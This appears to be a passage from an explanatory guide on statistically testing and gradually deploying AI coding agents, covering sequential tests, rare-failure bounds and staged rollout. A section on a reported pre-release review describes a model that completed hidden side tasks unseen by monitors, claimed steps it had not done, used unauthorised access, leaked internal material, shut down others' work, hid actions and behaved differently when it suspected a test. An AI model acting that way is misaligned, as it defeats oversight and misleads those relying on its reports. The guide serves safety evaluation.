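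Neither benchmark tests coding, each used only one harness, 26 tasks are very few, and newer models have appeared since. The findings are therefore weak evidence about any particular coding candidate, but a good reason to measure its consistency directly. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into real use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without review, but they do not propose numbers. They also keep safety separate from the overall score, as the firm's claim does.

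### A cheaper test for everyday changes

Few teams can run hundreds of tasks every time they edit a prompt. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a way to choose a small set of tasks that gives useful information when each task is run once. The method relies on published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. Those results cover 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, generally with four attempts at each task.

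For each task, the method randomly draws one of the four attempts for every combination and correlates those results with the combinations' scores on the whole benchmark. It repeats this 10,000 times and ranks tasks by the correlation they exceed in 95% of the draws. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reach 0.50. The method then goes down the ranking and selects every task that fits within a fixed budget.

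It also gives partial credit, scoring each patch by the share of new tests it passes instead of as a pass or fail. Passing half the tests may be much harder on one task than on another, so it converts each task's result to the scale of the full benchmark before combining them.

Conn projects that nine tasks, costing $113 in total, would be enough to distinguish Claude Opus 5 at medium effort from Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort. The full set of attempts cost $3,064. But those two configurations are 20.3 points apart, five times the lead in the firm's example. The projection may also be optimistic because it uses the same published data that was used to select the tasks.

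In a trial of the method, Conn used eight tasks to revise the instructions for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The 13 evaluations cost $27.86 in total. The final version of the agent cost 58% less to run than the first and was cheaper on all eight tasks. Its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.33). Conn acknowledges that the result does not establish non-inferiority.

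Running only eight tasks costs little, but they may leave out a skill the firm needs, and one faulty task can distort the whole score. Conn has not tested whether these tasks work better than a random selection of the same cost. Published results also transferred poorly between harnesses. At low reasoning effort, they predicted that Luna would score about zero on the eight tasks, but in Conn's own harness it scored 20.4% on one run and 14.8% on another.

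The firm could not easily apply the method to its private tasks, because it would first need repeated results from many models on each task. While adapting its prompts to the candidate, it could use a small set of public tasks to catch large drops in performance and compare costs. To decide whether to promote the candidate, it still needs its 200 unseen tasks, and preferably several hundred more.

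## Stopping early and testing many candidates

Running several hundred tasks takes time and money, so a team has good reason to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer looks clear. It may also want to test several candidates or reuse the same tasks later. Each of these practices makes a false promotion more likely unless the team accounts for it in the analysis.

### Repeated looks

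Suppose two models are equally good. A single significance test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. If the team instead tests after every 40 tasks and stops at the first significant result, it gets five chances to be fooled in 200 tasks. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall error rates for doctors who check a trial repeatedly:

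| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that a false positive is certain with unlimited looks at the results. Half of false positives favour the candidate, so five looks raise the chance of wrongly declaring it better from 2.5% to about 7%.

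One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each. With five equally spaced looks, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. But this no longer holds if the team adds a sixth look or runs more tasks because the fifth was unclear.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every trial. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to look for regressions, meaning drops in an agent's performance after a change to its model, prompts or tools.

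The tester chooses an acceptable pass rate and a lower one that would count as a regression, such as the 90% and 80% in Bhardwaj's example. The tester then keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results at the lower rate to their probability at the acceptable rate. The ratio starts at 1. A pass has a probability of 0.8 at the lower rate and 0.9 at the acceptable rate, so each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A failure has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so each failure doubles the ratio.

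Let α be the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of missing a regression. The tester reports a regression if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and clears the agent if it falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 10%, these limits are 18 and 0.105. Either five failures in a row or 20 passes in a row would end the test.

Bhardwaj estimates that a fixed test with these error rates needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. The figure of 34 appears to be a mistake, because Bhardwaj's formulas give about 54 trials in both cases, so the sequential test needs about half as many trials as the fixed test. If the true pass rate is near 85%, between the two named rates, the average rises to about 80 trials, and some tests will run past 109.

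Bhardwaj also ran the test on agents for shopping, customer support and code generation, using four models. With nominal error rates of 5% and 10%, it stopped after 22 trials on average, 78% fewer than a fixed test of 100. But every agent passed every trial, so the experiment measured how quickly the test clears an agent that never fails, and couldn't show whether it detects a drop in pass rate. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

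Until those results appear, the error rates rest on Wald's theory, which assumes independent trials and a constant pass rate. Bhardwaj warns that a provider may break these assumptions by reusing stored answers or updating the model during the test. A team should also shuffle its tasks, because if it runs the easy ones first, it may clear the agent before reaching the hard ones.

### Betting on the disagreements

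Bhardwaj uses Wald's test to compare one agent with a fixed pass rate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a sequential test for paired comparisons. The test is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a team may check at any time without raising the stated error rate.

As in McNemar's test, only the tasks on which the models disagree count. The tester starts with an imaginary stake, E, of 1. Before each disagreement, the tester bets a fraction λ of the stake that the candidate will be the model that passed:

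- If the candidate wins, multiply E by 1 + λ.
- If the incumbent wins, multiply E by 1 − λ.
- If E reaches 1/α, promote the candidate. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

PACE sets λ at 0.5 and α at 0.05, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Eleven wins and two losses give a stake of 1.5¹¹ × 0.5², or 21.6, which passes the threshold. The firm's earlier result of 30 wins and 22 losses gives only 0.05. Even the most favourable λ, picked after seeing the results, would give only 1.9.

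A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a stake of 20. It wins each disagreement at most half the time, so the average multiplier is at most ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1. The average stake therefore can't rise above 1, whatever rule the tester uses for stopping. If the tester stopped on reaching 20, and this happened more than 1 time in 20, the average stake would be more than 20 × 1/20 = 1, which is impossible. The general result is Ville's inequality.

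A team can write more tasks after an unclear result and continue from the current stake. It can't do this with an ordinary p-value, as Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*. But the team must choose each bet before seeing its result, and it can't reset the stake to 1 after a bad run, because that would give the candidate a second chance.

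The choice of λ strongly affects power but not the guarantee. The table gives the number of disagreements needed for the stake to reach 20 at its typical rate of growth.

| λ | Candidate wins 58% of disagreements | Candidate wins 75% | Candidate wins 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 250 | 47 | 32 |
| 0.5 | Usually never | 23 | 12 |
| 0.8 | Usually never | 78 | 12 |

The best λ is twice the share of disagreements that the candidate wins, minus 1, so PACE's value of 0.5 suits a candidate that wins 75% of them. With λ at 0.5, the stake tends to shrink if the share is below about 63%, and more tasks will not usually help. If the firm's true gain is 4 points and the models disagree on 26% of tasks, the candidate's share is 58%, and the firm would need a λ of about 0.15 and about 970 tasks.

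Being able to stop at any time also reduces power. With 1,000 tasks, a single test for improvement at the 5% level would detect that 4-point gain about 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for the betting test, even with λ at 0.15.

PACE tests whether a candidate is better, while the firm's first claim only requires it to be no more than 5 points worse. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) builds such a tolerance into the bet. For the firm, each task would score 1 for a candidate win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and multiply the stake by 1 + λ(score + 0.05). With λ at 0.3, the firm's 30 wins, 22 losses and 148 ties give a final stake of 20.9. That is enough for a 5% error rate, but the firm's 95% interval allowed only a 2.5% chance of false promotion, which requires a stake of 40. No fixed λ gives a stake that high.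 A result that met the margin in one planned test can therefore fall short in a test that allows stopping at any time.

Zhou and colleagues also consider which results people should check when a model judge has already graded everything. Checking mainly the cases where the judge is unsure can slow the test down. If people rarely check the confident verdicts, each one they check has to stand for many others. A single surprise could then wipe out the stake, so the tester has to keep every bet small. Their method checks a case more often the further the true result could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer human labels than the alternatives on question-answering and academic-knowledge tests, but they did not try it on code.

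### PACE's experiments

ZayxShawn tested PACE on agents that improve their own prompts. The agents used small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and mostly solved school mathematics problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the prompt. Many such systems keep any edit that raises the score on a small set of problems, a rule called greedy acceptance. ZayxShawn compared this rule with PACE on the same 40 problems in every round and checked each decision on 120 others.

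In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Greedy acceptance kept 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run, and 30 to 42% brought no gain on the 120 problems. PACE kept only the real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. With the largest model, accuracy rose by 74 percentage points under PACE and 54 under greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the gap could be due to chance. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 57 points under both rules. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth about 18 points, PACE recovered only 14 on average, because it sometimes lacked enough evidence to accept a real gain.

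In another experiment, where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance still kept 13 to 21 edits per run. Of these, 72 to 100% were false gains, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run on average.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems performed about as well as PACE in both experiments. The results are therefore good evidence for using some statistical test, but weak evidence that a team needs PACE in particular. They come from a single author, one family of small models and three to five runs per setting. The experiments also tested only prompt edits, whereas a new model can change an agent's behaviour in many ways at once.

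The 5% guarantee covers one candidate at a time, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. A team that tests 100 unfit candidates could expect to promote up to five of them.

### Releasing one answer

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, use an e-process to decide when an agent that repeatedly tests and revises a program should release the current version. That decision concerns one answer to one task, while promotion depends on how a model performs over many tasks. An agent that released only correct answers could still solve fewer tasks than the incumbent.

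Cho and Sun's rule compares each version's test score with the scores of earlier programs that looked good but were wrong. The more unusual the score would be for one of those programs, the more evidence it adds for release. Cho and Sun tried the rule on short Python problems, with ten attempts at each. The rule used 30 visible tests, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. With false releases limited to 10%, the rule released nothing on the 30 problems that the model never solved, while a rule based on the model's confidence released wrong programs on 23 of them. Cho and Sun's rule released correct programs on 114 of the 148 problems that the model solved at least once.

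The guarantee assumes that, whatever the previous scores were, each new score on an unsolvable problem is no more favourable than a random draw from the earlier failures. This is doubtful because the agent could keep resubmitting a wrong program that passes all 30 visible tests, and by Cho and Sun's figures, six perfect visible scores in a row are enough for release. A new model may also make different mistakes, so the team has to collect a new set of failures after each promotion.

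### The best of several candidates

Suppose the firm tests five candidates, each on its own 200 tasks, and all five have a true pass rate of 70%. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, and the highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. The winner therefore looks about 3.8 points better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

The inflation is smaller if all five candidates run on the same tasks, because an easy set helps them all equally. It also shrinks if the candidates really differ, because the winner then owes more of its lead to ability. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for both:

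inflation = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is 1.16 for five candidates, e is the standard error from luck that the candidates do not share, and s is the standard deviation of their true pass rates. If each pair of candidates disagrees on 26% of the 200 tasks, e is about 2.5 points. The inflation is then about 3.0 points if all the candidates have the same true pass rate, and 2.3 points if s is 2 points.

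Testing several candidates also raises the error rate. If each of five unfit candidates has a 2.5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 12.5%. Farzaneh and Simeone recommend controlling the error over the whole set of candidates. The simplest way is to divide the permitted error by five, which means using a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. The interval for the firm's 4-point lead would then run from about −5.3 to +13.3 points, and the candidate would narrowly miss the margin it met when it was the only one tested.

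Correcting the winner's inflated score does not show whether the better model won. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates two models with true pass rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. Its correction reduces the inflation, but the models remain hard to rank.

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in systems like PACE's, where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the researchers reused the same problems to choose among them. With 16 problems, the final score under greedy acceptance was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 unseen problems. The gap was about 7 points with 64 problems, which is close to the firm's 60 tuning tasks, and 1 to 5 points with 256.

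They point out that choosing the best of several rewrites before testing it, or reusing the problems from round to round, voids PACE's guarantee. They also found that, over whole runs, stricter acceptance rules did not produce better instructions than greedy acceptance. One of those rules chose a winner on half the problems and confirmed it on the other half. The system reused both halves in every round, so this result does not count against confirming a winner on fresh problems.

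Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 problems not used in the selection removed the average bias. But each estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a fresh set also has to be large enough to measure the gain precisely.

### Rules for reusing a test set

The firm can use the 60 tuning tasks to choose among its five candidates, then run only the winner and the incumbent on the 200 unseen tasks. Sixty tasks may not identify the best candidate, but choosing this way will not inflate the winner's result on the 200. The firm should base its decision on those 200 alone, because including the 60 would inflate the result.

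If the winner fails, testing the runner-up on the same 200 tasks creates another chance of a false promotion. The firm should decide beforehand whether to allow this and, if so, divide the permitted error between the two attempts.

Testing another candidate next month raises the same problem. Twenty unfit candidates, each tested at the 5% level, would produce one false promotion on average. A firm that expects ten candidates a year could limit the total risk of a false promotion to 5% by testing each at the 0.5% level. In the betting test, this raises the threshold from 20 to 200. With λ at 0.5, a candidate would need at least 14 straight wins instead of 8, so the firm would also miss more real improvements.

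Reusing the tasks can also put new candidates at a disadvantage. The firm may have chosen the incumbent partly because these 200 tasks happened to suit it, and rerunning it on the same tasks does not remove that advantage. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect but could not isolate it. After each decision, the firm can move the used tasks into its tuning set and replace them with new ones.

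## Bounding rare, serious failures

The firm's second request depends on how often the candidate makes serious mistakes, which pass rates do not measure. Before the candidate may merge documentation corrections without review, the firm needs 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 2,500 of them contain a serious defect. (The firm's figures in this section are again invented.) Suppose the candidate writes 200 corrections in testing and engineers find no serious defects. A model that introduced a serious defect in 1 of every 100 corrections on average would still have about a 13% chance of the same result.

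### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a serious failure in one run. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

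p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 clean runs, the upper limit is 1.5%, or 1 in 67, which is far above the 1 in 2,500 (0.0004) that the firm can accept. To meet that standard, the firm needs 3/0.0004, or about 7,500 runs without a serious failure.

If one run fails, the firm has to find the failure rate p at which n runs would produce at most one failure 5% of the time. That rate is about 4.74/n, so the firm would need about 11,900 runs.

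| Serious failures observed | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 7,500 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 11,900 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 15,700 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 19,400 |

The firm has to choose its row before testing. If it planned 7,500 runs and extended the test to 11,900 after a failure, a model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 2,500 would get a second way to pass, which would raise its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The firm has already chosen the first row, because its claim rules out any model that has a serious failure during the tests.

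That choice means good models will often fail the test. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a quarter of what the firm allows, would have only a 47% chance of completing 7,500 runs without a failure. It would have a 67% chance of passing a test of 11,900 runs that allowed one failure.

Small tests can miss rare failures. There is about a 90% chance that a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would not appear in a 1,000-run test. If a firm then merged 10,000 changes, it would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure.

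The rule also covers only failures that graders notice. If the firm's engineers miss a third of the dangerous mistakes planted in their sample, as in the earlier example, the firm needs about 11,200 clean runs instead of 7,500.

Grading is the main cost. At 12 minutes each, 7,500 reviews take 1,500 hours and cost $150,000. Merging without review saves $20 a change, so the firm would have to merge 7,500 changes to recover the money. At 1,500 documentation corrections a year, that would take five years, and the firm will have changed models long before then. Running the same 200 tasks 38 times would not adequately replace 7,500 different tasks.

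### Where testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish failure rates below about one in 10 million per hour.

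The firm's limit is much looser, so the paper's result does not rule out testing for it. Whether testing is feasible depends on the number of inputs a system must handle correctly, and a firm can run many tickets at once. But the limit tightens as the harm grows. If a serious defect cost $40 million, the break-even rate would be 1 in 2 million, and the firm would need 6 million runs without a serious defect.

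Fixing the cause of each failure and carrying on brings quickly diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing finds frequent faults early, so later fixes remove rarer ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without a failure. If the firm edits its agent's prompt after a serious failure, it has a new agent and has to count clean runs from zero again.

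Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record says about the future. For someone with no other knowledge of the software, they put the chance of a further period t without failure, after a clean period t₀, at:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 7,500 clean corrections, the chance that the next 750 are also clean is 91%, but the chance for the next 7,500 is 50%.

A laboratory's good record gives only limited assurance about its next model. If all n earlier products met a requirement, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight good models in a row would therefore leave a 1 in 10 chance that the ninth is unfit. Even this estimate assumes that the ninth resembles the other eight, which is doubtful when each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

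Adding a second checker helps, but the firm has to test the pair together because it cannot simply multiply the two failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught nine in ten serious defects reduced a rate of 1 in 250 to 1 in 2,500. If a reviewing model with the same average record misses half of this agent's mistakes, the rate falls only to 1 in 500.

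Statistical testing still has a place in safety engineering. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends such tests for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use, which is probably their weakest assumption for coding agents. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody can convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

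### Anthropic's 24-hour review

In February 2026 Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ready for its own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which covers its abilities and safety, explains that staff could previously use a new model as soon as its training results looked good enough. This model was so much more capable that Anthropic feared it might do damage inside the company's systems, so it added a step before giving staff access.

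For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), interpretability (the study of a model's internal activity) and security ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included:

- An automated audit, in which software put the model through invented situations. The team also ran a version that suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test.
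- A replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, with monitoring of what the model did.
- Tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities.
- Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's. In these tests it refused to steal keys or weights, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the findings, and staff received the model on February 24.

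The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. Versions of the model used access that nobody had given them, made internal material public, or shut down other people's work along with the job a researcher wanted stopped. In rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. Nearly all the incidents involved versions earlier than the one Anthropic shared with partners. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts on its assigned tasks, not pursuing a separate hidden aim.

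Anthropic gives three reasons why the review missed this. Its automated auditor has difficulty simulating very long sessions, and the worst behaviour is so rare that the team would have needed many such sessions to see it. Only a small group used the model, which limited the variety of situations it was used in. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

A short test had little chance of finding these failures. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. At those rates, a team would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt to get around restrictions, and about 1.5 million to have the same chance of seeing clearly dishonest behaviour. The rate per task is higher because a long session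 contains many responses. At 1 in 10,000, a session of 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of containing an attempt.

This is Anthropic's account of its own process, and outsiders cannot check the number of incidents. But the company had little commercial reason to invent a failed safety check.

Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, rehearsing the tests on an earlier version first and running more of them inside the real agent software. The review has no section of its own in the company's next cards, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes more realistic audits. These used real isolated machines and Anthropic's own code, and the model appeared to find them hard to distinguish from real use. Monitoring again found attempts to get around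 restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same in July. These figures are only upper bounds, so they cannot show whether the true rate has fallen.

### When a test looks like a test

An agent that works for hours on a networked machine may run into outages, missing permissions and other users' running jobs. A simulation has to invent all of this and keep it consistent. Replaying real prompts is more realistic at the start, but once the candidate does something the original agent didn't, the record contains no response to it. Evaluators then have to rebuild the original environment or invent the response.

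The model may also suspect that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that it privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from their main behavioural test suite. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, clean results make it look safer than it is.

If suspicion fell on 29% of runs at random and the firm discarded them because they reveal nothing about normal behaviour, it would need about 10,500 clean runs instead of 7,500, a moderate increase. The more serious problem is that suspicion is not random. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that it was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown. The results that matter most would therefore be the least trustworthy.

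Anthropic considers the 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Anthropic found somewhat more suspicion in Mythos 5 than in many recent models, although its measures of suspicion disagreed. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of suspicion, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. This is fairly good evidence that suspicion was not hiding extreme misbehaviour in the situations they tested, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in long sessions that the tests do not reproduce.

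Critics think such conclusions can still be too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, and that monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss what it doesn't write down. Most of the evaluating models also came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

The example firm's tickets, code and harness are all real, which gives it an advantage over a laboratory that invents scenarios. It should still look for clues that would let an agent recognize a test. For example, the firm earlier removed the repository's history so that agents could not find the answers, but a repository with no history may itself look like a test. A history that ends just before the task would look more natural.

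### A lower failure rate can mean more harm

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as, by almost every measure, the best-aligned model it had released, but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

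Expected harm is the number of actions times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. A better model can lower the failure rate but raise the other two, for example if a firm lets one model merge documentation corrections, then lets its successor merge changes to configuration files as well.

| One year (invented figures) | First model, documentation only | Successor, with configuration files |
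|---|---|---|
| Changes merged without review | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Serious failure rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected serious failures | 1 | 2 |
| Average harm of each | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected harm | $50,000 | $800,000 |
| Review time saved | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The successor fails half as often per change but does 16 times as much harm, and the firm loses money by trusting it. The old limit of 1 failure in 2,500 changes assumed that a defect costs $50,000. At $400,000 per defect, the break-even rate is 1 in 20,000. The successor easily meets the old limit but fails more often than the new one allows.

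A paired comparison cannot detect this problem, because it gives both models the same tasks and permissions. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Mythos Preview. Every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies rated all the versions Anthropic had used as lower risk than recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The added risk came from the model's greater ability and the new uses this made possible. Staff gave it more access and checked on it less often. It also tended to choose less obvious ways of doing a task, which made casual supervision harder.

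Verma and Tkeshelashvili object to the mountain guide comparison because it treats the risk as a choice made by adventurers who trust a human expert. They see people who depend on AI as more like passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine. This is a fair point about who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. But the total risk is still the failure rate multiplied by exposure, and a more reliable engine can also lead an airline to fly more people over longer distances.

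### Evidence beyond clean runs

If the firm cannot grade 7,500 runs, it can change the system so that less depends on the model's failure rate. Johnson and Butler recommend this approach for aircraft computers in *Design for Validation*. They say engineers should design a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities they cannot measure accurately.

Restricted permissions are the clearest example of a way to bound rare, serious failures. A small program can reject any merge that touches a file outside the documentation. Engineers can read the whole program and test it thoroughly, which they cannot do with a language model. The program must run where the agent cannot alter it. A written instruction is much weaker protection, because earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally tried to get past an obstacle after an explicit warning not to. The firm still needs evidence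 about the corrected text, because the program only checks which files a merge touches.

Reversible actions reduce the harm of each failure and therefore the testing needed. The firm needs about 3C/B clean runs, where C is the average cost of a serious defect and B is the saving from skipping a review. If undoing most mistakes before they spread cuts C from $50,000 to $5,000, the firm needs about 750 clean runs instead of 7,500. But restoring the old text does not help a reader who has already run the wrong command. The firm could hold each correction for a day before publishing it, but would then have to check that somebody looks at the corrections in that time.

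Past failures can show where to look for more. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. A firm running a trial can create those conditions, for example by withholding a permission or breaking a tool, and see whether the agent stops and asks.

Suppose the candidate behaves well in 300 such stress tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. If the conditions arise in 1 of every 100 real tasks, and serious failures never happen otherwise, the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would take 30,000 clean runs to show that. But the assumption that serious failures happen only under the chosen conditions is very hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress tests of software mainly as a way to find bugs, because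 nobody can define everything that puts a program under stress. So 300 clean results give only modest support for trusting the candidate, though a failure in a stress test is a good reason to refuse it.

Near misses provide more data than completed failures. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw the model try to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeed in about 0.01%. A team that recorded only the successes would have had about a fifth as many events to study. Anthropic noticed related behaviour in training before it released the model to staff, and had some concern about it, but nobody knew how it would carry over to real work. The firm should likewise log every action that its permissions block, because a low count of successes may only mean that the model is not yet good enough to get past them.

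Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, with pre-release tests in a supporting role. Mythos Preview's history supports this, since real use revealed what the review had missed. But monitoring often detects an action only after the model has taken it, and nobody can reliably retrieve internal material once it is public. The firm therefore needs its restrictions in place from the candidate's first day of real work, however closely people monitor it.

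## Running the probation

The candidate can start real work once it has passed its tests and the firm has restricted what it can access. With each stage of the probation, more people and code depend on it. The example firm has 50 engineers, who together merge about 200 agent-written changes a week. The table gives the firm's plan for replacing the incumbent while people still review every change.

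| Stage (invented figures) | Candidate's work | Supervision | Conditions for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, 2 weeks | Copies of about 200 incoming tickets | The firm records the output and never uses it | Complete logs, no serious failure, a tested switch back to the incumbent |
| Small group, 2 weeks | About 40 merged changes from five engineers | Engineers approve each edit and command, and a colleague reviews the result | An explanation for every out-of-scope attempt, and reviewers who can keep up |
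| Larger group, 8 weeks plus 30 days to count reverts | A random half of all tickets | Normal review of every pull request, plus audits | Live measures within limits set in advance |
| General use | Nearly all tickets | Normal review, with fewer audits | None |

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the candidate works on real incoming tickets, but nobody uses its output. Whenever an engineer gives a ticket to the incumbent, the firm's software copies the ticket and the current code to a separate machine and starts the candidate there. Tools that affect other people, such as those that post comments or publish packages, need harmless stand-ins.

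Shadow runs can reveal how the candidate handles this week's vague tickets, slow servers and missing permissions, and how much it costs to run. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of embodied agents, such as robots. Shadow runs exposed faults in how upgraded components retried failed actions, all of which isolated tests had missed. In the example firm's shadow runs, both models also attempt the same tickets, so the firm can make a paired comparison on work too recent for either model to have seen in training.

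A shadow run cannot show how the candidate responds to a reviewer's comments or how its code behaves in live use. Grading can also be biased, because an engineer who has just merged the incumbent's patch will tend to treat it as the right answer. The firm should have other engineers grade a sample of both models' patches without knowing which model wrote which.

Testing whether the agent can merge documentation corrections without review requires a different kind of shadow run. The agent marks each correction it would have merged, and an engineer who can't see the mark reviews the correction as usual. The firm can then count the defects that would have been merged.

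### From a few engineers to everyone

A small group can reveal common faults and everyday irritations but may miss rarer faults. If a fault affects one change in ten, there is a 99% chance that it will appear at least once in 40 changes. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 33%. Five volunteers are also unlikely to represent the other 45 engineers.

GitLab, which sells software for storing, reviewing and releasing code, publishes a *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* for its code-completion feature. The guide recommends, but does not require, giving a new model first to the team that builds the feature, because its members know the current models well enough to notice differences in speed and correctness.

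GitLab must then release the model to all its staff. Their larger volume of requests helps the company find out whether it needs a bigger quota from the provider, extra processing of the model's output or bug fixes. Some customers can't switch in time, so GitLab may exempt them before it releases the model to everyone else, preferably a percentage at a time.

Under GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, each feature team controls a new model's release with a feature flag, a setting that turns something on or off for chosen users. The team starts with a small percentage, raises it gradually while watching performance, and turns the flag off if problems appear. GitLab usually allows one to two weeks for a new version from the same provider, and one to two months for a complex change such as a new provider.

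Neither document sets a numerical threshold for moving to the next phase, so another firm can copy the order of the phases but has to choose its own conditions for moving between them. A code completion is also less risky than an agent's work, because the developer sees it before accepting it.

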